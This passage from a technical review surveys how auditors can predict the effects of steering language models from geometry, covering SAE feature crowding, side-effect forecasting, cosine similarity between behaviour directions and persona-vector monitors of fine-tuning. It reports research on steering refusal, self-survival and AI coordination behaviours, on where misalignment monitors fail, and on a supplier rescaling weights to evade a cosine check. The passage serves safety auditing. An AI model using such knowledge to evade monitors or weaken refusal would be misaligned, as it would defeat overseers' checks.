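Crowding can't itself cause the steering effect, because the SAE isn't part of the model. The model responds to h + αv_f in the same way whatever other directions the SAE contains. Deleting a neighbouring direction from the SAE would change the crowding score but not the effect of steering. If crowding does predict steering, this is probably because SAE training places many directions in regions of activation space that matter for the behaviour.

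Neighbouring features seem to have somewhat similar effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* replaced some features in a steering set with close neighbours of the top-ranked ones. In the best case, the success rate at making Llama 2 7B's text less toxic rose from 80.8% to 85.3%, but most gains were below two percentage points.

However, cosine similarity is a poor guide to which other features will move. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) removed single features from the output of a feed-forward layer in the small model Pythia-160M and measured the change in features of the residual stream just after it. Removal had a strong effect in 70% of pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all the candidate pairs tested. But those high-similarity pairs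 accounted for only 6% of the strong effects, so a lower similarity did not rule out a strong effect.

### How hard a feature has to be pushed

Khan and colleagues measured steering cost on refusal. They steered each candidate feature at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 while the model answered 100 safety-related prompts. The outcome was the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate B by at least 10 percentage points:

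α* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}.

If crowded features need less steering to reach the threshold, density and α* should have a negative rank correlation. The last column below includes features that never reached the threshold, ranked as if they had the highest α*.

| Model and layer | Features that responded | Correlation, responsive features only | Correlation, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
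| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| The same layer, SAE four times as wide | 89 of 100 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | about 0 | +0.28 |

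The strongest result, −0.546, comes from Gemma 2 9B. The last column is the fairer guide because an auditor doesn't know beforehand which features will respond. At layer 22 of the smaller Gemma, the result in that column is less than half as strong.

The ranking also doesn't determine which coefficient an auditor should use. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict log α*, their regression explained at most 7% of the variance on held-out features, and at layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B it did worse than predicting the mean. They attribute this to the coarse set of strengths, since most features ended up at 2, 3 or 5. That is probably only part of the reason, because the same coarse set also limits the rank correlation. The geometry was better at separating features that needed a coefficient of 3 or less from those that needed more. It ranked a random feature from the first group above a random one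 from the second 61% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In one comparison, geometry predicted α* better than a single steered run did. With the wider SAE on Gemma 2 2B, neighbour density had a rank correlation of −0.44 with α*, compared with −0.34 for the change in refusal after one run at α = 1.

Khan and colleagues also found that the neighbours of easy features pointed towards refusal about 3.4 times as strongly as the neighbours of hard ones. But a feature that itself points towards refusal will tend to have neighbours that do too, so this doesn't show that the neighbours contribute anything. The refusal measure is also rough, because it relies on set phrases such as "I cannot". In a check against an independent judge, it detected only 57.5% of refusals. Khan and colleagues argue that the true correlation is therefore stronger than the reported one, but this holds only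 if the missed refusals are unrelated to crowding.

### Where the ranking broke down

At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, close to the output, steering often made the text incoherent and the correlation was no longer significant. Khan and colleagues say that the same coefficient pushed about 2.5 times as hard there because the activation norm was about 188, compared with 75 at layer 22. But the push grew in proportion to the activations, so it was no stronger relative to them, and this explanation seems incomplete. In Gemma 2 9B, nearly half of the features at layer 36 never reached the threshold.

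On Qwen3-8B, the sign of the correlation reversed. The features that never responded tended to be the crowded ones, so an auditor who applied the Gemma rule would have started with some of the worst candidates. Among features that did respond, crowding had no relation to steering cost. Khan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Qwen SAE's use of BatchTopK, but the Llama SAEs also used it and their correlations were negative. The Qwen SAE's training also filtered out certain unusually large activations, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

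### The candidates had already passed a causal test

Khan and colleagues could compute crowding without running the model, but their candidate features had already passed the causal filter described in the previous section. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, where crowding worked best, only 75 of 300 features had passed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether crowding can rank features that nobody has yet tested causally.

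They adapted this filter from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). The original version steers each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It checks whether steering raises the probability of the words that the feature's decoder direction appears to promote. Keeping only features with high scores raised the average result on a steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later layer. Much of the selection of usable features may therefore happen in the causal filter, before any geometric measure is applied.

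### Forecasting side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether static measurements can predict how cleanly a feature steers. Duan added the decoder directions of 300 features in each of four settings (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a published SAE) at the last token of Wikipedia passages.

The first outcome, stability, is the average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|, where Δᵢ is the change in the model's output scores on passage i and Δ̄ is the average change. Stability is near 1 if steering always shifts the scores along the same line. The second outcome, collateral spread, counts the features in a later layer's SAE that move by more than 0.05. Duan usually divides this count by the size of the change in the output scores, so that a large effect alone doesn't give a feature a high spread.

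Duan then predicted these outcomes from four families of measurements:

| Family | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder geometry | Crowding, and the lengths and alignment of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors | SAE weights |
| Direct-logit footprint | How the decoder direction would shift the output scores if no later layer changed it | SAE weights and the model's output matrix |
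| Activation statistics | How often, how strongly and how unevenly the feature is active | Recorded activations |
| Co-activation | Which other features are active at the same time | Recorded activations |

Unlike Khan and colleagues' crowding measure, Duan's uses absolute cosine similarities, so it counts directions that point opposite ways, like the pairs in Bal's toy model, as close neighbours.

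A combination of the families, excluding activation strength, predicted the raw collateral count with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.63 on held-out features. Geometry alone reached 0.51 in GPT-2 and 0.54 in Llama, but 0.33 in Gemma and only 0.09 in Pythia. The Llama figure needs correcting because decoder directions in that SAE differ in length and Duan added each at its own length, so some features were steered more strongly than others. When Duan divided the collateral count by the size of the effect, the correlation for geometry alone fell to 0.27.

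For a practical test, Duan fitted a model on some of the features, ranked the others from clean to messy, and steered the two ends of the ranking on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 features. GPT-2's ranking used geometry alone and the others used the combination:

| Setting | Stability: predicted clean | Stability: predicted messy | Collateral per effect: predicted clean | Collateral per effect: predicted messy |
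|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both outcomes, and its collateral result was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Among the larger models, Llama has the most convincing collateral result, a reduction of about a quarter with effects of equal size in the two groups. The Gemma result is nearly useless in practice. A group of randomly chosen features scored 0.434, so the ranking avoided some messy features but didn't find any cleaner than average.

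All of this steering was very weak. In the three smaller models, the groups' average KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions was at most about 0.007, whereas Khan and colleagues needed steering strong enough to change whether the model refused. When Duan doubled the steering strength in GPT-2, the stability advantage remained but the collateral advantage was no longer significant.

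### The method carried over better than the predictor

The best single predictor differed between the models Duan tested. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which had a rank correlation of 0.47 with collateral. In Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46), the direct-logit footprint was the best predictor of collateral. In Gemma, the strongest link was between encoder vector length and stability (0.35).

Duan distinguishes between a method that transfers and a predictor that transfers. If the method transfers, an auditor can fit the predictors to measured side effects in a new model and expect a useful ranking of its features. If a predictor transfers, the auditor can assume that steering crowded features causes more side effects in the new model too, without fitting anything. Duan found reasonable evidence that the method transfers, but none that the predictor does. An auditor therefore still needs enough access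 to steer some of the new model's features and fit the predictors, and can then rank other features without intervening on them.

Changing the SAE can change the results even when the model stays the same. Duan replaced Llama's SAE of about 32,000 features with one of about 128,000, using the same layers and texts. Many predictions still worked, but ranking by geometry alone no longer separated clean features from messy ones on either outcome. The direct-logit footprint gave the only significant result, which was for stability, whereas the narrower SAE had given one for collateral.

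A predictor can carry over from one model to another under more restricted conditions. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's output matrix to its intermediate hidden states and recorded how often this already gave the correct next word. Across 24 matched two-answer concepts, the peak rate predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Scores from Gemma 2 2B also predicted steering in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.88.

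Billa's measure has an advantage over crowding because it uses part of the computation that produces the model's answer. Steering towards a word works if the added direction, passed through the output matrix, favours that word, and the measure captures something close to this. But the measure needs a single correct word, and behaviours like refusal and flattery don't have one. On five concept groups with different formats, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.

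Crowded features may also be easier to steer but have more side effects. Khan and colleagues found that they usually need less force, and Duan found that in GPT-2 they disturb more features downstream. An auditor who picks features because they are easy to steer could therefore be picking ones with more side effects. Khan and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to later work.

### A screening rule with invented numbers

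Suppose an auditor has 100 candidate features and wants to find the 20 that change refusal at the lowest steering strength. Each steering run tests one feature at one strength on the full set of prompts. Trying eight strengths on every feature would take 800 runs, so the auditor ranks the features by neighbour density and tests only the 50 or 25 most crowded.

The table shows how many of the 20 easiest features to steer this would be expected to find. The audit is hypothetical, and the counts assume that crowding and steering difficulty follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. The ranking strengths are close to those Khan and colleagues measured.

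| Rank correlation between crowding and cost | Test 50 features (400 runs) | Test 25 features (200 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.55, as in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 | 16 | 11 |
| −0.22, as in Llama at layer 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 0, a random order | 10 | 5 |
| +0.28, as in Qwen3-8B | 7 | 3 |

With the strongest ranking, an auditor who skips half the runs misses 4 of the 20. That trade-off is good for someone who needs a few features that work, but poor for someone who has to certify that no small push can switch off a safety behaviour, because any of the four missed features could be the one that switches it off. With the Llama ranking, an auditor who skips half the runs misses seven, only three fewer than with a random order.

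The auditor could also save runs without using geometry. If refusal rises steadily with the coefficient, they can start in the middle of the eight strengths and keep halving the range. This finds α* in at most four runs per feature, or 400 in all, without missing any features. A geometric screen has to do better than this search, although the search would fail where strong steering makes the output incoherent.

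Geometry has done better at choosing a layer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steered along the difference between average activations on examples with and without a behaviour. They scored each layer by

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the steering direction and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. This needs recorded activations. On multiple-choice questions in three models, trying five strengths at only the three best-scoring layers took 15 runs instead of 110 and kept a median of 97% of the improvement. The result for longer answers was similar, at 90% to 100%. But a related measure couldn't reliably predict which individual answers steering would change once the model wrote freely.

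Dividing by the spread may be important. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours by the size of the difference between the two groups, without dividing by the spread, and found no meaningful relation to steering quality. Its task was also harder, because it compared different behaviours rather than layers for the same behaviour.

### Calibrating on a new model

The auditor first has to calibrate the strength of the push to the size of the new model's activations at the chosen layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets it as a fraction of the activation's norm, h := h + α‖h‖v, with v of length 1. The auditor still has to find the usable range. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests finding the largest coefficient before the output degenerates, then choosing the best value below it while limiting the loss of text quality.

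The auditor then has to measure whether crowding predicts steering outcomes for this model, layer and SAE, and whether the correlation is positive or negative. The sample should be random and include features that don't respond, since leaving them out would have hidden the reversal in Qwen. With 50 features, the 95% interval around a rank correlation extends nearly 0.3 on either side, so an auditor can distinguish a correlation of −0.55 from zero but not one of −0.22.

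Testing those 50 features at eight runs each takes 400 runs, as many as the screen saved in the invented audit. Screening by crowding therefore saves runs only with a larger pool. With 1,000 candidates, a full sweep takes 8,000 runs, while calibrating on 50 and then testing the more promising half of the rest takes 4,200. If side effects matter, the auditor also has to measure them on the calibration features, at the steering strength they intend to use. They have to repeat the calibration whenever someone replaces the SAE.

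## Similar directions and shared behaviour

Besides checking how crowded an SAE's directions are, an auditor can compute a direction for each behaviour of interest and compare these directions. Suppose a developer steers a model to refuse less often, and the auditor wants to know whether this will also make the model flatter users or invent facts. Experiments give only weak support for the idea that steering along the refusal or flattery direction will change the other behaviour too if the two directions are similar, though this seems reasonable to expect. Researchers have had more success tracking how far a model moves along a single trait direction during fine-tuning.

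### Computing a contrastive direction

A contrastive direction is a difference of averages, like the refusal direction described earlier, taken over pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour. For flattery, a researcher gives the model a question followed by an answer that agrees with the user's opinion, then the same question followed by an answer that disagrees, and records the activation at the answer each time. This gives

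v = (1/N) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two answers in pair i, and N is the number of pairs. If two pairs give differences of (2, 0) and (3, 2), then v = (2.5, 1). Anything the two activations share because of the question cancels out. But v still contains everything that differs consistently between the answers, which may include their tone or length. Computing v requires recorded activations for both answers, but no intervention.

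### Steering one behaviour and measuring another

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) computed such directions for seven behaviours in four models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, favouring the model's own survival, preferring short-term reward, and coordinating with other AI systems.

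Raj then steered along each direction and measured the other six behaviours. The score Bⱼ is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing behaviour j when it chooses between two answers. The transfer from behaviour i to behaviour j is

T(i→j) = Bⱼ(steered along vᵢ) − Bⱼ(unsteered).

Raj tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven behaviours at seven depths in four models, for a total of 1,176 transfers. Every push was 20% as long as the average residual-stream vector at its layer, which avoids the uneven pushes that made Cacioli's layers hard to compare.

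Cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.290 with the signed transfer across the 28 combinations of model and depth. Because this is an average over the combinations, differences between models or layers can't have produced it. The averages for single models ranged from 0.214 to 0.372. Raj recomputed the correlation for all 5,040 ways of reassigning the seven behaviour labels. The p-value was 0.0002, or 1 in 5,040, the lowest this test can give, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

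A correlation of this size is still little help in predicting any one transfer. If cosine and transfer followed a joint bell-shaped distribution, then for any two pairs of behaviours, the pair with the higher cosine would also have the higher transfer about 60% of the time. When Raj ignored signs and compared the size of the cosine with the size of the transfer, the correlation was only 0.042 (p = 0.598), which corresponds to about 51% by the same calculation. The cosine therefore only weakly predicted whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower another, and essentially did not predict by how much.

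Part of the problem is that the cosine between two directions is the same in either order, while steering flattery may change refusal more than steering refusal changes flattery. The transfers were also small, averaging 3.6 percentage points at the depth where they were largest and 0.6 to 1.6 points elsewhere, so noise may have lowered both correlations.

On two-choice questions, the directions controlled their own behaviours. At the strengths Raj selected, steering moved the intended behaviour by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. But in free writing, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised a judge's hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4.

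*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) studied the effects of steering two traits at once. The traits interfered destructively only when steering could move both, while traits the model already showed by default persisted. An auditor would therefore need to know how steerable each trait is, which cannot be determined from the angle between the two traits' directions.

### What the angle leaves out

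The gradients from the earlier comparison of features explain why cosine predicts so little. Let gⱼ be the gradient of behaviour j's score. For a small push, steering along vᵢ changes behaviour j by about

α · vᵢ·gⱼ.

The cosine compares vᵢ with vⱼ, but this effect depends on vᵢ and gⱼ. The direction vⱼ describes how activations differ between two kinds of answer, and the gradient describes what the model would respond to. Any gradient can be split into a part along vⱼ and a remainder r perpendicular to it, gⱼ = c·vⱼ + r, which gives

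α · vᵢ·gⱼ = α·c·(vᵢ·vⱼ) + α·(vᵢ·r).

The cosine reflects only the first term. The second can have either sign and any size.

For example, let vᵢ = (1, 0) and vⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. If gⱼ = (0, 1), steering along vⱼ changes behaviour j by 0.8α, but steering along vᵢ doesn't change it. Now let vⱼ = (0, 1) and gⱼ = (1, 1). The two directions are perpendicular, but steering along either one changes behaviour j by α. An auditor who can compute gradients can estimate vᵢ·gⱼ directly and doesn't need the cosine.

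### How pooling tasks created a false pattern

Cosine similarity might work better for directions that are meant to do the same thing. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *Steerable but Not Decodable* with function vectors, which are contrastive directions for tasks. To get one for antonyms, Nadaf took the average activation on prompts with worked examples of antonyms and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model give the antonym.

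Nadaf wrote eight phrasings for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and checked whether a vector from one phrasing also worked on the others. Across six models, this gave 4,032 ordered pairs of phrasings.

An earlier study pooled three tasks and found a correlation of −0.572 between the vectors' cosine similarity and their transfer accuracy on each other's prompts. The negative correlation mostly reflected which tasks happened to have high cosines, because in two of the three, steering hardly worked even on the original phrasing.

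Pooling tasks can reverse the correlation between cosine and transfer accuracy, as an invented example shows. In one task, three pairs of phrasings have cosines of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and transfer accuracies of 70%, 72% and 74%. In a second, much harder task, the cosines are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the accuracies are 0%, 2% and 4%. The correlation is exactly 1 within each task, but it is −0.81 across all six pairs because the harder task has the higher cosines.

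With 12 tasks, the pooled correlations in Nadaf's six models ranged only from −0.20 to 0.13. A regression on the task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points.

This does not prove that cosine is irrelevant, for two reasons. First, the regression fits a single slope for all tasks, so it would miss cases where cosine helps in one task and misleads in another. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations within tasks ranged from −0.51 to 0.28, with an average near zero. Second, several tasks had little variation left to explain. On the same model, for example, antonym vectors scored 73.8% on their own phrasing and 74.4% on the others.

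How well a vector steered its own phrasing, an interventional measure, was the better predictor. It correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with how well the vector steered the other phrasings.

### Different directions with similar effects

Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have the same effect. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

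Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found more mixed evidence in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, and tried to steer the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, where it raised the share of responses mentioning the professor cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

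Where the vector came from made little difference to its effect. Across the datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the test dataset, and at 0.22 with its own effect on the dataset it was built for. The 0.97 is partly an artefact, because both effects came from the same questions and unsteered responses. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation was 0.75, about as high as the noise in such small samples allowed.

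The geometry only partly matched these results. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of the four cues were similar, with cosines from 0.49 to 0.82, but the fourth vector was not similar to any of them. A vector built on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, increased acknowledgment on MMLU, although its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.33 to 0.46, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three datasets.

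Nguyen and colleagues compared these vectors at the layers they used for steering, which differed between settings. Even two vectors for the same purpose might point in different directions at layers that far apart, so the low cosine similarities are hard to interpret.

They also built vectors by gradient descent, adjusting each one until the model was likely to write a chosen sentence about the cue or hints. These vectors were almost perpendicular to the contrastive ones, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04, yet the two kinds had similar effects. The cosines come from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the contrastive vector's effect was only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. This weakens the comparison, because two vectors with almost no effect would also appear to have similar effects.

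Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found a clearer link in one of the three models they studied, all of which generate both text and images with the same weights. For each concept, they computed one direction from sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from edited pairs of images. They steered image generation with the text direction, and text generation with the image direction. They scored transfer as a ratio, where 1 means the transferred direction steered as well as the one built for that medium.

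In the middle layers of UniAR, the average was 0.84 for images and 0.74 for text. UniAR also had the strongest link between cosine and transfer. For text directions applied to images, their rank correlation was 0.76 over 21 combinations of concept and layer range. Across all three models, with both kinds of transfer averaged, the correlation was 0.38.

The exception was Emu3.5, where the two directions were nearly perpendicular for every concept except colour. Text directions still steered its images, with an average ratio of 1.10, so an auditor who relied on the cosines would have missed this effect. The ratio is probably high largely because the image directions worked poorly, scoring only 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 in UniAR.

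Zeng and colleagues' best correlation may be so much higher than Raj's because they compared directions for the same concept, while Raj compared directions for different behaviours.

### Choosing an inner product

Cosine similarity depends on an inner product, which is the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product counts all coordinates equally, but a matrix M can weight them differently:

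⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv.

The vectors u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. Their cosine under M is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 if M weights the first coordinate four times as heavily as the second, and −0.6 if the weights are swapped.

No single weighting is obviously right, because the residual stream's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Ignoring normalisation, someone could multiply everything components write to the stream by an invertible matrix A and have each component apply A's inverse before reading. The model's outputs would stay the same, but the ordinary cosines between vectors would change unless A only rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled them.

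In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" to choose the weighting in a principled way. It uses the model's output matrix, which has one row γ(w) for each token w and turns the final hidden state into a score for each token. If Σ is the average of γ(w)γ(w)ᵀ over the tokens, the inner product is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

Under this weighting, concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, should be perpendicular.

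In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether rescaling activations using Σ helps carry concept directions from one language to another. They took a direction such as male to female in one language, mapped it into a second language's activations with a rotation, and measured its cosine with the direction computed in the second language. They compared this method with a version that rescaled the activations first. As a control, they rescaled using a matrix with the same eigenvalues as Σ but random eigenvectors.

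Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real Σ beat the plain method 50.3% of the time and the fake Σ beat it 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference). Both improved the cosine by about 0.001 on average. Neither the special directions of Σ nor rescaling in general made a measurable difference.

This result doesn't rule out a better inner product for predicting steering, because the test compared directions across languages and didn't steer one behaviour to change another. Acharya and colleagues also applied Σ⁻¹ to activation directions, but the argument about arbitrary coordinates supports Σ⁻¹ only for directions built from the rows of the output matrix. Multiplying the activations by A turns an activation direction v into Av, and each γ has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀγ to keep every score γ·h the same. For activation directions u and v, uᵀΣv then stays the same, without the inverse.

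That version is the average of (γ·u)(γ·v) over all tokens, so it is positive when the two directions tend to push token scores the same way. An auditor can compute it from the output matrix and the two directions, but it doesn't account for what later layers do.

The choice could matter a great deal because Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions lie disproportionately where the output matrix varies least. Σ gives those parts little weight, while Σ⁻¹ magnifies them. Raj used only the ordinary cosine, so it is still unknown whether either alternative would predict those 1,176 transfers better.

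### Following one trait during fine-tuning

The stronger evidence for trait directions comes from research on emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, it may start giving harmful answers on unrelated topics.

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are contrastive directions for character traits such as "evil". As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the method, they contrasted activations when a prompt asked the model to show a trait with activations when a prompt asked it to suppress the trait. To track a trait during fine-tuning, a researcher runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and computes

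Δs = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · d,

where d is the trait direction, scaled to length 1, and each h̄ is an average activation. Chen and colleagues found that these vectors predicted the personality changes that fine-tuning produced. They also tested the vectors by steering. Adding an "evil" vector made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment.

*Where is the Mind?* calls persona vectors the "mechanistic basis" of emergent misalignment. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because steering along a direction doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the behaviour only through that direction.

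The directions are somewhat stable during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early versions of a model and used them to steer the finished base model. For one trait, a vector from after 210 billion training tokens raised the judged trait score by 5.2 points, compared with 11.3 for the finished model's own vector. The effect did not increase steadily with training, and a vector from after 1.25 trillion tokens raised the score by only 1.0.

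Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report a harder test of tracking in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts and measured movement along each direction. They also had a judge score the models' responses. They counted a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored responses were misaligned.

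They fitted each monitor to runs on four datasets, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others:

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions, linear fit | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One "evil" persona vector, linear fit | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation change in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
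| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

(A random forest combines many decision trees, so it can learn non-linear patterns.)

The choice of directions mattered. With the same random forest, seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%. The first and third rows differ in fitting method as well as number of traits, so they don't show that seven traits are better than one. With a linear fit, the seven trait directions missed more dangerous checkpoints than the single persona vector.

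The monitor detected misalignment, but it gave little advance warning. In 16 of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the responses crossed the threshold. The alarm came earlier in 4 runs and later in the other 4.

Nghiem and colleagues used steering only during set-up, to choose a layer where the trait directions strongly affected the text. They didn't remove the movement along these directions from a fine-tuned model to see whether the misalignment disappeared. The monitor's accuracy is therefore evidence of a reliable association, but they state that it doesn't identify the cause.

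### Why calibration makes the difference

Nghiem and colleagues asked an easier question than Raj, who used the angle between two separately built directions to predict an effect that nobody had measured in advance. They kept the directions fixed and used training runs with known outcomes to learn how the amount of movement related to the amount of misalignment. This fitting step linked geometry to behaviour, which a cosine alone does not do.

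The fine-tuning runs also changed the models in similar ways. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in movement among the calibration runs, so a new run usually resembled one already used to calibrate the monitor. A developer who steers along an arbitrary direction may change the model in a way that no calibration run did.

The distance a model moves, even along the main axis, is not enough to show how misaligned it has become. Two Llama runs moved about equally far along that axis, but one gave misaligned responses 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In another test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous training did. The monitor still separated the two kinds of run well because it used the pattern across all seven traits. It missed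 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

The monitor's success depended on having dangerous examples in its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues removed three datasets of harmful advice from an expanded calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. A monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 2.5 14B, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration on that model. The monitor also failed when the model was misaligned before fine-tuning began. An auditor who receives a finished model from a supplier, with no trusted earlier version, could be in that position.

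*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that no series of doses measured in behaviour has been reported for this monitor or the other internal detectors it reviews. Without one, an auditor can't tell the smallest shift these detectors would catch.

### Predicting behaviour from behaviour

An auditor who can query the model may not need its activations for this. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the trait appeared in others. The two rates followed a simple relationship,

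Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For each pair of subjects, much the same line fitted all five models, with R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.9 or more. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model they had left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. This is a useful baseline for persona vectors, since it needs only the models' outputs and a previously fitted line.

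Mukherjee and colleagues also found that steering and fine-tuning can have different effects. When they fine-tuned only three layers at a time, unsafe behaviour spread less to other subjects if those layers were late in the model. After training on medical advice, for example, the slope b for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Steering Qwen2.5 14B, however, produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers. An auditor therefore can't use steering to work out which layers fine-tuning would have to change for a trait to spread.

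### Trait directions in the weights

Researchers can also compute a trait direction from weights. Fierro and Roger describe one method in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They fine-tune one copy of a model on responses that show a trait and another on responses that show its opposite, then subtract:

w = θ⁺ − θ⁻,

where θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the two sets of weights. Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights steers it. On flattery tests that differed more from the training data than earlier tests had, this worked better than steering with persona vectors, especially at changing what the model answered and not just its tone.

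For monitoring, Fierro and Roger measured the cosine between w for "evil" and the weight difference from a new fine-tuning run. Apart from what they call "a few weird cases", higher cosines identified the runs that used data known to cause emergent misalignment. (Weight differences can also reveal hidden triggers, as a later section describes.)

This comparison of two directions has an advantage over Raj's because both directions come from fine-tuning and the researchers already know how training along w affects behaviour. But some of the "evil" directions also came from emergent-misalignment datasets, so part of the success may be due to similar training data.

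To build w, the auditor needs permission to fine-tune copies of the original model. After that, the check requires only the weights from before and after the supplier's fine-tuning, so the auditor doesn't need to run prompts or find a misaligned response. Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary and doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number would be very actionable. A dishonest supplier could also rescale pairs of weights after fine-tuning, as in the ReLU example. This would add a large weight difference that pulls the cosine towards zero, although an auditor might notice its size.

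## Circuits inferred from weights without interventions

The comparison with Fierro and Roger's trait directions treats a model's weights as one long vector. An auditor can also multiply individual weight matrices together to find which components are connected. The goal is to identify a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out a task. Researchers have found real circuits this way, but they have also found many large connections that the model doesn't use, and they needed activations to tell the two apart.

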